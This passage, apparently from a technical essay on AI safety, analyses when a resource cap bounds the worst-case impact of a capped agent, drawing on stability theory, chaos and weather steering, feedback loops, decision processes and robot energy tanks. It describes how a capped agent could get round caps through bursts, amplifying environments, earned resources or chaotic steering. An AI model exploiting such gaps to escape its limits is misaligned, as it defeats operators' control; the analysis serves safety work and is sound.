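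|x(t)| ≤ h(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest |u| up to time t)

The comparison functions h and g are continuous, equal zero when their size argument is zero, and increase with it. The function h bounds the remaining effect of the starting state and decays to zero over time, while g bounds the effect of the agent's input. Textbooks call these functions β and γ, but those letters already stand for the offset and the gain.

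For example, suppose a help desk has a backlog of x emails. The staff clear it at a rate proportional to its size, while the agent adds u emails a day. Then x′ = −x + u, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. In this case, h is |x(0)| times e^(−t), and g is the largest value of u. If the backlog starts at 100 emails and the agent adds at most 3 a day, the backlog after five days is at most 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 emails.

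In a linear system like this one, recovery from disturbances when left alone is enough to ensure that small inputs have small effects. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, points out that this fails in general. Sontag gives the example

x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u

With no input, x decays to zero from any starting point. But each unit of input has more effect when x is larger, and a constant input of u = 1 drives x to infinity in finite time.

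We can calculate ω exactly for this system if it starts at rest and impact means the largest value that |x| reaches. Arctan x grows no faster than the agent adds input, because the −x term only slows it down. After a total input of R, arctan x is therefore at most R, and x is at most tan R. The agent can get arbitrarily close to this bound by applying the input in a short enough burst. So ω(R) = tan R when R is below π/2 (about 1.57), and ω(R) is infinite otherwise.

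Sontag shows that a different controller turns the system into

x′ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)u

The new term −x³ outweighs the input when x is large, which makes the system input-to-state stable. If the system starts at rest, x never exceeds the largest value of u.

But that limits how fast the agent spends, while a resource cap usually limits the total. An agent with a total of 2 units can spend them in one burst at a million units an hour, which pushes x past 100,000 before the units run out. Faster bursts push x higher without limit, so ω(2) is infinite even though the environment is input-to-state stable. If the meter also limits the rate to 10 units an hour, x stays at or below 10 however long the agent runs.

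A weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, fits a budget better. It replaces the largest input with an accumulated one:

a(|x(t)|) ≤ h(|x(0)|, t) + ∫ g(|u(s)|) ds

where a is another increasing function. If g(u) = ku, the integral is at most kR, and a cap on the total limits the response. If g(u) = u², bursts can make the integral as large as one likes, but a rate limit U keeps it at or below U × R. If g flattens out instead, slow spending has the larger effect and the bound grows with the horizon.

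Sontag's example x′ = −arctan x + u has this integral property but fails the best-known test of stability, input-to-state stability. The pull back towards zero is always weaker than π/2, so a constant input of π/2 makes x grow forever. An agent with a finite budget can't sustain that input. Since the pull only ever moves x towards zero, a total input of R moves the system by at most R from rest, which makes a resource cap very effective here.

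Sontag explains that input-to-state stability is about whether suitable gains exist, not about their exact values. This is a drawback for someone who needs an actual number I. A theorem of this kind establishes that some bound exists, but it can't justify any particular cap until someone writes down h and g for the environment in question.

### Two environments in which lowering the cap does not help

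Suppose that any positive input produces 1,000 units of impact, and that further input adds nothing. Then ω(0) = 0 and ω(R) = 1,000 for every R above zero. A fire alarm works roughly like this, since a press just hard enough to trigger it empties the whole building.

The worst-case response is finite here, so a guarantee of "at most 1,000" holds at every cap. But lowering the cap from 100 dollars to 1 cent doesn't reduce the worst-case impact, and if the largest acceptable impact is 999, the only safe cap is zero. The dam's light switch was less extreme, because a cap of half a cent kept the valley dry. Making a trigger environment safer requires reducing the 1,000 units, for instance by draining the lake or disconnecting the gate.

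Now suppose the impact is k times the input, where k is fixed but unknown and could be arbitrarily large. Each possible environment is Lipschitz, with constant k. But the world model has to cover all of them, so ω must be the supremum over environments as well as behaviours, and it is infinite for every R above zero. With a cap of 1 cent, an environment with k = 200,000 produces 2,000 dollars of damage. If the operator cuts the cap to a hundredth of a cent, an environment with k = 20 million produces the same damage.

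The guarantee therefore requires a single limit on amplification that holds across all possible environments, rather than a separate limit for each. If an engineer can show that k is at most 500, a cap of 2 dollars limits the damage to 1,000 dollars.

Unbounded amplification can also come from the environment's starting state. *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity* (Teel and Hespanha, 2004) constructs systems that recover exponentially fast without input but that arbitrarily small, fading inputs can drive to infinity. The simplest example has two quantities, x and y. At each step, y becomes the agent's input, and x is multiplied by a factor that depends continuously on the product xy. The factor is 0 when xy = 0 and 2 when xy = 1, and its absolute value never exceeds 2.

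If the agent puts in nothing, both quantities are zero after two steps. But suppose x starts at 1,000 and y at 0.001, and the agent puts in 0.0005 and then halves its input at each step. The product xy stays at 1, so x doubles at every step. After 20 steps x is above a billion, while the agent's total input is still below 0.001. For the same growth with a thousandth of the input, x has to start a thousand times larger. A bound on amplification therefore needs a limit on the starting state too.

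Astolfi (2007) argues in *A remark on an example by Teel-Hespanha with applications to cascaded systems* that such unstable behaviour may be so exceptional that simulations don't detect it. This is somewhat reassuring if the inputs are accidental, but an agent might find the exceptional input deliberately.

A Lipschitz condition can help if it applies to the environment's law of motion. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues consider a system that starts at rest and whose output is at most proportional to its state and input. Such a system has a finite gain if its equations of motion have globally bounded partial derivatives and it returns to rest exponentially fast when left alone. Teel and Hespanha's continuous-time example also returns to rest exponentially fast, but it isn't globally Lipschitz.

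### Local and global bounds

A global bound holds at every cap. A local bound holds only for inputs up to some size R₀, and possibly only for some starting states. The example with ω(R) = tan R shows how different they can be. For totals up to 1, the bound ω(R) ≤ 1.6R is correct:

| Total input R | Worst case, tan R | 1.6R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
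| 1.5 | 14.1 | 2.40 |
| 1.6 | infinite | 2.56 |

An engineer who tested only inputs up to 1 would find a modest, steady response and could not tell from those results that 60% more input removes every limit on it. Using a constant measured near normal operation outside that range requires a reason to believe that the environment works the same way there.

For a capped agent, a local bound can be enough. Hilborne, Lanzon and Khong (2025), in *Input-restricted stability of continuous and discrete time nonlinear feedback systems*, observe that engineers rarely need a system to withstand every possible input, because they often know something about the inputs in advance, such as their maximum energy. They prove stability for a restricted set of inputs, and give examples of feedback systems that are not stable for all inputs of finite energy but are stable below a threshold. A resource cap restricts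 inputs in the same way. If the meter is complete and the agent can use at most R, a bound that holds for every input that uses up to R is as good as a global one.

The range has to cover every input the cap permits, including those no ordinary user would try. It also has to allow for other people's inputs. Suppose somebody else's input of 1 has pushed the tan R system from rest to x = 1.56. An agent with a cap of 1 can now send it to infinity, even though the same cap would have limited the impact to 1.56 if the system had started at rest. A certificate based on a local bound should therefore state both the cap and the permitted range of starting states, and someone has to check that the environment is in that range when the agent starts.

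### Bounds on expected impact and on the chance of disaster

When the environment is partly random, each behaviour has a range of possible impacts. One can then bound either the expected impact, meaning the average weighted by probability, or the chance that the impact exceeds I. Both versions use the worst permitted behaviour:

E(R) = sup of the expected impact over behaviours costing at most R

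P(R) = sup of the chance that impact exceeds I over behaviours costing at most R

The two-line proof still works with "expected impact" or "chance of exceeding I" in place of "impact". The averaging is only over the environment's randomness. Averaging over typical behaviours as well would be a mistake, because the agent chooses its behaviour and may choose an untypical one.

A bound on expected impact also limits the chance of disaster. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds I is at most its expected value divided by I. Suppose an agent does at most 2 dollars of expected damage per dollar spent and may spend up to 100 dollars. The expected damage is at most 200 dollars, so the chance of more than 5 million dollars of damage is at most 1 in 25,000. That may be acceptable for one agent, but an operator who runs 25,000 of them could still see one such disaster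 on average.

A limit on the probability of large damage does not by itself limit the expected damage. Suppose the chance of damage exceeding 1,000 dollars is 1%. If the damage in those cases is 10 million dollars, the expected damage is at least 100,000 dollars. Adding a ceiling on the damage does bound the expected damage. For example, if the chance of exceeding 1,000 dollars is at most 1 in 10,000 and the damage can never exceed 5 million dollars, the expected damage is at most 1,000 + 5,000,000/10,000 = 1,500 dollars.

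A cap can also give a probabilistic guarantee when the amplification factor k has no upper limit. Suppose there is good evidence that the chance of k exceeding any number s above 1 is 1/s. The expected value of k is then infinite, so no positive cap bounds the expected impact. But with a cap of 1 dollar, the chance of more than 1,000 dollars of damage is 1 in 1,000, and halving the cap halves that chance. This guarantee depends entirely on the evidence for the distribution of k, especially for very large values that nobody has yet seen.

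Control theory also has probabilistic versions of input-to-state stability. In one that Sontag mentions, noise-to-state stability, the system settles with high probability into a region whose size is proportional to a limit on the noise. That suits wind or sensor error, but an agent can time its inputs to do the most damage, so a guarantee for a capped agent still needs the supremum over its behaviours.

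### What each form assumes and allows

| Form | Bound | What it assumes about the environment | What one can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz | ω(R) ≤ LR | Changing the input by some amount changes the outcome by at most L times as much | R ≤ I/L is safe |
| Gain without offset | ω(R) ≤ γR | Free actions have no impact, and no behaviour does more than γ per unit spent | R ≤ I/γ is safe |
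| Gain with offset | ω(R) ≤ γR + β | At most β is ready for release, and each unit spent adds at most γ | R ≤ (I − β)/γ is safe if β ≤ I; otherwise this bound justifies no cap |
| Power law, α between 0 and 1 | ω(R) ≤ cR^α | Returns diminish, even if the agent splits its spending | R ≤ (I/c)^(1/α) is safe |
| Ceiling | ω(R) ≤ S | At most S is within the agent's reach | Any cap is safe if S ≤ I |
| Input-to-state stability | h(start, time) + g(largest rate) | The effect of the starting state fades, and bounded inputs have bounded effects | A rate limit bounds impact once h and g are known; a cap on the total may not |
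| Integral input-to-state stability | h(start, time) + accumulated g(rate), as a limit on a(impact) | The effect of the starting state fades, and the rest depends on accumulated input | A cap on the total bounds impact if g(u) ≤ ku; if g grows faster, add a rate limit |
| Local | Any of the above, for R ≤ R₀ | The same, within a stated range of inputs and starting states | The same conclusions within that range, and none outside it |
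| Expected impact | E(R) ≤ m | The average is limited for every permitted behaviour | The chance of exceeding I is at most m/I |
| Chance of exceeding I | P(R) ≤ p | Large impacts are rare for every permitted behaviour | Impact stays within I with a chance of at least 1 − p; rare disasters may have any size |

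## How a bound grows with time and with feedback

A bound that holds for an hour may fail over a year, because the agent's changes keep having effects in the environment. The bound should therefore include the time horizon. Let ω_T(R) be the worst-case response when we count impact up to step T, where a step can be any interval that suits the environment, such as a second or a day.

### From one step to many

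An environment has a one-step Lipschitz constant L if, whenever two copies of it receive the same input, the difference between them one step later is at most L times what it was before. If the copies keep receiving the same inputs, after T steps they differ by at most L^T times the original amount. Doubling the number of steps squares this factor, so with L = 1.1, a difference of 1 can grow to 117 in 50 steps and to 13,781 in 100.

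A capped agent can act at every step, so we have to add up the effects of its inputs. Let d(t) be the distance at step t between the world with the agent and the baseline world, let u(t) be the agent's input at that step, and suppose each unit of input moves the world by at most K. Then

d(t+1) ≤ L × d(t) + K × |u(t)|

A unit that the agent spends at step s accounts for at most K × L^(T−1−s) of the distance at step T. If L is at most 1, no unit accounts for more than K, so ω_T(R) ≤ KR at every horizon. If L is above 1, this limit is largest for a unit spent at step 0, so ω_T(R) ≤ K × L^(T−1) × R.

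The simplest example is the linear system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), which starts at zero. We can think of x as the number of people who believe a rumour. With a = 0.9 the rumour loses a tenth of its believers each day, and with a = 1.1 it gains a tenth. The agent has a total budget of 100 units, and each unit convinces one person.

| a | Largest x by step 50 | Largest x by step 100 | Largest sum of x over 50 steps | Largest sum of x over all time |
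| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 10,672 | 1,252,783 | 116,391 | no limit |

With a = 0.9, the peak never exceeds the budget. Each unit adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the sum, which gives the limit of 1,000. With a = 1.0, the peak stays at 100 while the sum grows forever, so over an unlimited horizon the peak has a bound but the sum does not. With a = 1.1, one early input of 100 reaches about 10,700 by step 50. Keeping x at or below 100 would require a cap of 0.94 units for a horizon of 50 steps and 0.008 units for 100 steps.

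A tester can miss the differences between the three environments if the agent happens to spend its whole budget on the last step of a trial, because x then ends at 100 in all of them.

The factor L^T can also greatly overestimate how much differences grow. Suppose an environment doubles every difference on odd steps and halves it on even ones. Its one-step constant is 2, so the bound after 50 steps is 2^50, or about a million billion, although no difference ever more than doubles. Measured over two steps at a time, the constant is 1, and so is the bound after 50 steps. When a one-step constant gives an absurd bound, it is worth measuring over longer steps before concluding that the environment has no useful bound.

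### Chaos

The rule x → 4x(1−x) turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. If we write x as sin²θ, the rule doubles the angle θ, so a small difference between two starting values typically doubles at each step. Since 2^30 is about a billion, two sequences that start one billionth apart typically become completely different after about 30 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny difference grows each step. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive exponent in a system that stays bounded is the usual sign of chaos.

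The worst-case constant for this rule is 4, because its graph has a slope of 4 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 1. Since 4^15 is also about a billion, the bound L^T allows a difference of one billionth to grow to full size in only 15 steps. An agent can cause growth this fast. At exactly x = 0, the rule leaves x where it is, but if an agent nudges x from 0 to one billionth, x reaches 0.74 after 15 steps. A guarantee therefore needs the worst-case constant, because the Lyapunov exponent describes a typical starting point and an agent can choose to act at an atypical one.

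A smaller cap mostly delays the full effect. Cutting the nudge to a thousandth of its size adds a delay of about 10 steps in the typical case and 5 in the worst case. The bounded range still limits the damage however long the agent runs, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. How useful that limit is depends on which outcomes the range includes. A chaotic pendulum in a glass case is harmless throughout its range, but the weather's range includes a hurricane that hits a city instead of staying at sea.

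### How fast small disturbances grow in the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to 1966 work by Charney and colleagues, which used an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent experiments start two runs of the same detailed model from almost identical states. The difference between the runs levels off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

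If disturbances of every size doubled every five days, one that started at a billionth of full size would take 150 days to reach full size, and each further halving would add five days. In physics-based models, smaller disturbances grow faster, so each halving adds less time. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest disturbances in two such models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The growth starts at small scales and spreads to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it is stronger than ordinary chaos.

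Suppose, using invented figures, that halving a disturbance to the weather delays its full effect by four days, halving it again by two more, then by one, and so on. Then no amount of halving can delay the full effect by as much as eight days. Beyond that time, a tighter cap on the size of the disturbance doesn't reduce the worst-case response at all. How closely the real atmosphere follows this pattern is still in dispute.

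AI weather models mostly lack the effect, although they often forecast better than physics-based ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found it in none of the AI atmosphere models they trained themselves, which agrees with earlier results from Selz and Craig. Small differences still grew exponentially, so the models were chaotic, but the smallest differences grew no faster than the larger ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the gap to training data that leave out small, fast processes. To test this, they trained 12 neural networks of the same design on data from a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the data were. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. Training on the complete data gave roughly the right exponent but made forecasts of the slow variables about seven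 times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model of the real atmosphere, showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect, while the version that advances one hour at a time showed something like the butterfly effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as expected, but the models did not reproduce the fast early growth of small errors well. The evidence for the second finding is thinner, because it comes from forecasts that started on a single date in June 2021, and at a scale of about 400 kilometres three of the models began with errors that had already reached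 full size. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with much smaller errors at that scale, and those errors did not grow as expected.

A model can forecast well and still amplify small inputs far too little, which is a problem for anyone using it to bound amplification. A verifier that used the 24-hour Pangu-Weather as its world model could certify a cap that would fail under a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make the fair point that our understanding of the butterfly effect also comes largely from numerical models, which have their own faults.

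Vonich and Hakim draw a more optimistic conclusion about predictability. They adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed, and did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and forecasts kept some skill for over 30 days. But the version of GraphCast they used has a one-degree grid, which is too coarse to include the processes that make errors grow fastest. The same adjusted starting states cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%. Much of GraphCast's improvement therefore came from compensating for its own faults, and the result is weak evidence that small disturbances in real air grow slowly.

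### Sensitivity and steerability

A sensitive environment is also steerable if an agent can choose which outcome it gets. Steering takes foresight as well as sensitivity.

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that chaos can let small inputs steer a system. A chaotic system keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if they were stable. The controller waits until the system comes near a chosen cycle, then slightly changes one adjustable setting so that the system lands on a path leading into that cycle. It repeats these small corrections to keep the system there. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because the controller can calculate the corrections from past measurements. The same changes would hardly affect a system that already followed a stable cycle.

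When the permitted corrections are small, halving their maximum size at least doubles the average time before the controller captures the system. Noise can also push the system out again, which restarts the wait. So a tighter limit on each action may only delay an agent that has plenty of time.

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to steer a system using imperfect knowledge of its state. They used the Lorenz-63 model, three equations whose solution traces the two wings of a butterfly and switches between them at irregular times. One simulation stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy measurements of it, every 8 steps, and uses them to run three forecasts. If any forecast switches wings, the controller gives the nature simulation a small push at each of the next 7 steps. The controller succeeds if that simulation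 stays in one wing for 8,000 steps.

*Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy* (Nagai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists the success rates from that experiment, with 40 runs per setting. One loop around a wing takes about 75 steps.

| Size of each push | Forecast of 151 steps | 188 steps | 226 steps | 301 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 2.5% | 55% | 97.5% |
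| 0.2 | 2.5% | 27.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 17.5% | 20% | 52.5% |

With a long forecast, a push of 0.05 nearly always worked, though it is less than 4% of the typical measurement error. With a short forecast, pushes ten times as strong nearly always failed. Miyoshi and Sun also found random pushes ineffective. Seven pushes of 0.05 in each of 1,000 forecast cycles could add up to as much as 350 units, so a cap on the total might stop a controller that a limit on each push would allow.

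A better control method can succeed with shorter forecasts. Nagai and colleagues used a controller that searches directly for the pushes with the best predicted result. With pushes of 0.4, it succeeded in all 40 runs using forecasts of only 19 steps. With pushes of 0.05 or less, it failed in every run, even with forecasts of 57 steps. An agent can thus use longer forecasts to make up for weaker inputs, or the reverse. A cap based on tests of an agent that forecasts badly may be too loose for one that forecasts well.

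*Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2022) used a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude, in which small errors double in about 2.1 days. It counted the 200 highest peaks in a century as extreme events, about two a year. In some settings, well-timed pushes prevented these events with a success rate close to 1. Random pushes changed the course of the simulated weather but not how often extremes occurred.

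These are toy models, and more realistic ones give more modest results. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a 5-kilometre grid. Every hour for three days, their controller used a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The storm weakened even when the controller treated possibly less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas ocean cooling, in an earlier study, required about 100,000. But the treatment was strong, removing about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air, which is equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25% to 50%. The version that treated the fewest places failed, and Sawada and colleagues don't claim that the method is practical. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for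 Weather Intervention Design* (2025) simulated real weather and found that changing a single grid cell hardly reduced rainfall.

Steering one region also gets harder with time, because the rest of the atmosphere keeps disturbing it. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, derives an approximate limit on how long a controller can hold a region close to a chosen course:

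time ≈ (1/λ) × ln[ (s + λ) × E_in / (b × E_out) ]

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, and s is the rate at which the controller suppresses them inside. E_in and E_out are the initial errors inside and outside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. Because of the logarithm, if s is much larger than λ, doubling s extends control by only about one error-doubling time, which would be about two days in the 40-variable model.

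This partly eases the worry that an agent could aim a hurricane, but it helps bound only foreseeable impact. A worst-case bound on realised impact must also cover pushes that have large effects by luck.

### Feedback between parts of an environment

Suppose an agent with 100 dollars buys advertisements and spends part of the resulting sales income on more advertisements. Each advertising dollar brings in at most g1 dollars of sales, and the agent spends at most a fraction g2 of each sales dollar on more advertising. If g1 × g2 = 0.9, the agent spends at most 100 dollars, then 90, then 81, and so on, for a total of at most 1,000 dollars.

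In general, let u be the input from outside and e the total that enters the first part of the loop. At most g1 × g2 × e comes back around, so e ≤ u + g1·g2·e. If g1·g2 is below 1 and e is finite, we can rearrange this to get

e ≤ u / (1 − g1·g2)

The control theorist George Zames proved a general version, the small-gain theorem, in 1966. If two coupled parts each have a finite gain and the product of the gains is below 1, bounded inputs have bounded effects, even if the parts are nonlinear or change over time. The loop then multiplies effects by at most 1/(1 − g1·g2), which is 2 for a product of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The rumour with a = 0.9 is such a loop, in which today's believers feed back into tomorrow's, so its sum over time came to ten times the budget.

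When the product is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the bound. Someone who estimates 0.9 when the product is 0.99 understates the amplification tenfold, and at 1.0 the theorem gives no bound. The loop also multiplies offsets. If the two parts together produce 5 dollars' worth of effect without any input, a product of 0.99 can turn this into 500 dollars' worth.

For money, the operator can avoid the problem by capping the agent's total spending, including any earnings it spends. The agent then stops after 100 dollars of advertising, however much it sells. If the cap applies only to the initial balance, the safety claim has to include the factor of 10. No meter on the agent can stop feedback that runs entirely through other people, such as forum users and journalists who keep reacting to each other after the agent has left.

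The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a gain measures the size of a reaction, not its direction. If one part counteracts the other, the loop can shrink effects even when the product of the gains is 4. An immediate counteraction reduces the disturbance to a fifth, but one that arrives a step late overshoots, so the disturbance changes sign and quadruples at every step. A claim that relies on opposing reactions therefore needs a model of delays.

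When a network has more than two parts, checking each pair is not enough. If every part passes 2% of any disturbance to each of the others, the product of gains for any pair is 0.0004. But with 50 parts, each passes on 49 × 2% = 98% in total, so the network can multiply a disturbance by 50. With a 51st part, the total reaches 100% and the bound disappears. In an open environment, that extra part can join without the modeller's knowledge. This example may help picture how a local failure can spread through a whole system.

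### The same condition in decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a reward. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, where a discount d below 1 makes each step count d times as much as the one before. If the reward is the damage done at each step, the policy with the highest value is the most harmful behaviour available.

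Two Lipschitz constants describe the environment. K_R limits how much the immediate reward can differ between two states, per unit of distance between them. K_P limits, also per unit of distance, how far apart the next states can be if the agent takes the same action in both. Because the next state is random, this distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls a map with a constant below 1 a contraction. If K_P is below 1, differences between states shrink over time when the agent takes the same actions.

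*DeepMDP* (2019) gives the bound for the best policy. If K_P is below 1/d, the values of two states differ by at most

K_R / (1 − d × K_P)

per unit of distance between them. This is the small-gain formula again, with d × K_P as the gain of the loop from one step to the next. With d = 0.99 and K_P = 1.005, the multiplier of K_R is 1/0.00505, or about 198. With K_P = 1.02, d × K_P is 1.0098, and there is no bound. A change of 1.5% in one constant separates a usable certificate from none.

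For a limited number of steps there is always a bound. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) derives it by adding up one term per step, which gives K_R × (1 − (d·K_P)^T) / (1 − d·K_P). With d = 0.99, the multiplier of K_R is:

| K_P | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.000 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.005 | 79 | 197 | 198 |
| 1.02 | 169 | about 1.75 million | no bound |

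At 100 steps the last two rows differ by a factor of about two, so it would be easy to miss the difference in a short trial.

The discount also makes the result look better than it is. With d = 0.99, damage done after 459 steps counts for less than 1% of its real size. With K_P = 1.005, the permitted difference between two worlds grows without limit, reaching 147 times its original size after 1,000 steps, and the multiplier stays at 198 only because late damage hardly counts. People who live below a dam care as much about a flood in ten years as about one today, so a safety claim should state the discount or use a fixed horizon without one.

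If the claim concerns one particular policy, the bound must also account for how that policy reacts to changes in the state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) replaces K_P with the sum of two terms: the environment's sensitivity to its state, and its sensitivity to actions multiplied by how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. If an agent switches abruptly from one plan to another, the second term is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

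To apply the result for the best policy to a resource cap, we can make the remaining budget part of the state. The value of a state with budget R is then the largest expected discounted damage the agent can do with R, and the formula limits how much each extra dollar can add to that damage. But K_P must then also cover differences in budget, which requires that a slightly larger budget change the next state only slightly. In the dam's control room, the next state changes abruptly when the budget reaches the price of the light switch, so no finite K_P exists there.

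## Proving a bound when the world model is written down

Proving an amplification bound requires a fact about the environment that limits what it can return. When a robot touches a spring, a crate or a hinged door, the object can return energy that was put into it or that it already held, but it can't create energy. Engineers call such an environment passive. Hogan explains in *Interaction Stability* that one can store any amount of energy in a passive system but can't withdraw more than it holds. A cap on the robot's energy therefore limits the harm from contact, as long as the bound also includes the energy the environment held at the start.

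The general form of this idea is the dissipation inequality, which van der Schaft (2017) sets out in *Dissipative Systems Theory*. Give every state x of the environment a number S(x), never negative, that stands for the energy stored in that state. The environment is dissipative if some choice of S satisfies, for every starting state, every input and every length of time,

S(final state) ≤ S(starting state) + ∫ s dt

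Here s is the supply rate, the rate at which the environment receives energy from outside. For a passive environment, s is mechanical power, or force times velocity. The environment may lose energy, for instance to friction, but it can't create any.

The available storage is the most energy that anyone can get out of the environment, after subtracting what they put in:

Sₐ(x) = sup of −∫ s dt, over all inputs and all lengths of time, starting from x

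Van der Schaft proves that an environment is dissipative exactly when Sₐ(x) is finite for every x. Dissipativity implies finiteness because S is never negative, so the dissipation inequality gives −∫ s dt ≤ S(x) for every input, and therefore Sₐ(x) ≤ S(x). Such proofs are practical because a single function S that satisfies the inequality limits what the agent can extract through any behaviour, without a search through all of them.

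Suppose a robot can put at most R joules into the environment, and let impact be the energy that reaches a person. The person receives at most R + Sₐ(x), where x is the environment's state when the robot starts. This is the bound γR + β with gain γ = 1 and offset β = Sₐ(x), the available storage.

A passive environment can still be very dangerous. If the lake behind the dam holds a million cubic metres of water 50 metres above the valley, its available storage is about 490 billion joules. If an agent spends 1 joule on the switch, the bound is that storage plus the 1 joule the agent spent.

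The method also works for resources other than energy. Let the supply rate be γ times the agent's rate of spending minus the rate at which it does damage. The available storage is then the supremum of total damage minus γ times total spending, which is the smallest offset that works with that γ at every cap. In the chainsaw shop, it is 50 dollars with γ = 1, zero with γ = 2 and infinite with γ = 1/2. The gain of 1 for energy follows from physics, but to find a gain for money, somebody has to go through the shop's stock.

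### Contact with an environment that nobody has modelled

A robot can become dangerous by touching something harmless. In an example from Hogan, a motor moves a mass held by a spring and a damper, and pushes harder the longer the mass stays out of position. On its own, the machine is stable if

b × k > c × m

where b is the damping, k the stiffness, m the mass and c the strength of the controller. If it picks up an object, the object's mass adds to m. With b × k = 20 and c = 10, in matching units, a 1 kg machine is stable, but it shakes more and more violently once it holds an object heavier than 1 kg. The object contributes no energy. All of it comes from the motor, so a meter on the robot has to count what the motor draws during contact as well as the energy of the planned movement.

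The robot can't be tested against every object it might meet. For linear systems with one input and one output, *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems* (Colgate and Hogan, 1988) gives a condition to check instead. Roughly, the robot is stable in contact with every passive environment exactly when the robot is itself passive at the point of contact.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017) extend this to nonlinear systems in *Converse passivity theorems*. In one version, the robot has to absorb energy at a minimum rate. If ‖v‖² is the squared velocity added up over time, the robot must absorb at least ε‖v‖² for some ε above zero. Suppose someone now pushes the robot with an outside force f while it touches an unknown object. The work done by the push equals what the robot absorbs plus what the object absorbs. A passive object with nothing stored absorbs at least zero, so

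ε‖v‖² ≤ work done by the push ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖v‖

and dividing by ε‖v‖ gives ‖v‖ ≤ ‖f‖/ε. With ε = 0.5 the gain is at most 2, whatever the object is. The converse also holds. If the robot doesn't absorb energy in this way, there is at least one passive environment with which the pair has no finite gain.

The proof uses only one property of the object, passivity, and none of its equations. It also doesn't require the small-gain condition, because passivity accounts for whether a reaction opposes the motion.

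### Energy tanks

Many useful controllers are not passive. For example, a controller that stiffens a robot's arm halfway through a movement adds energy. An energy tank is software that makes any controller passive by giving it an energy budget. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*.

The tank is a running total T that starts at a chosen number of joules. When the controller commands a force w and the robot moves at velocity v, the software reduces T at a rate equal to the power, w × v. When the robot brakes and returns energy, T rises. Once T falls to a small threshold, the software blocks every command that would lower it further. The tank is therefore a resource cap enforced from outside the controller.

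Califano and colleagues give an example in which a constant force of 1 newton pushes a 1 kg mass, drawing energy from a tank that starts with 1 joule. After t seconds the tank holds 1 − t²/2 joules, so it is empty after 1.41 seconds. The mass is then moving at 1.41 metres per second, and its kinetic energy is exactly the 1 joule that the tank has lost. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) lists surgical robots and mobile robots among the machines that use tanks. The controller can be a neural network trained by trial and error, since the tank doesn't depend on how the controller picks its commands.

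The energy budget is hard to choose. If it is too small, the robot stops in the middle of its task. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) points out that if it is too large, the limit never takes effect and the tank becomes a formal trick for proving passivity. Some designs also refill the tank with energy that the robot would otherwise lose to friction, so the starting level no longer limits the total energy it can use. The same is true of an agent's starting budget when the agent can spend its earnings.

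A limit on energy also doesn't limit how fast the energy is released. A hundred joules released over 100 seconds averages 1 watt, but over a hundredth of a second it averages 10 kilowatts. For this reason, Califano and colleagues warn that people often confuse passivity with safety. Some tanks therefore have a valve that limits power. Combining the two limits is difficult. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe one design that strictly limits power but doesn't let the designer set the upper limit on energy.

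### One collision in numbers

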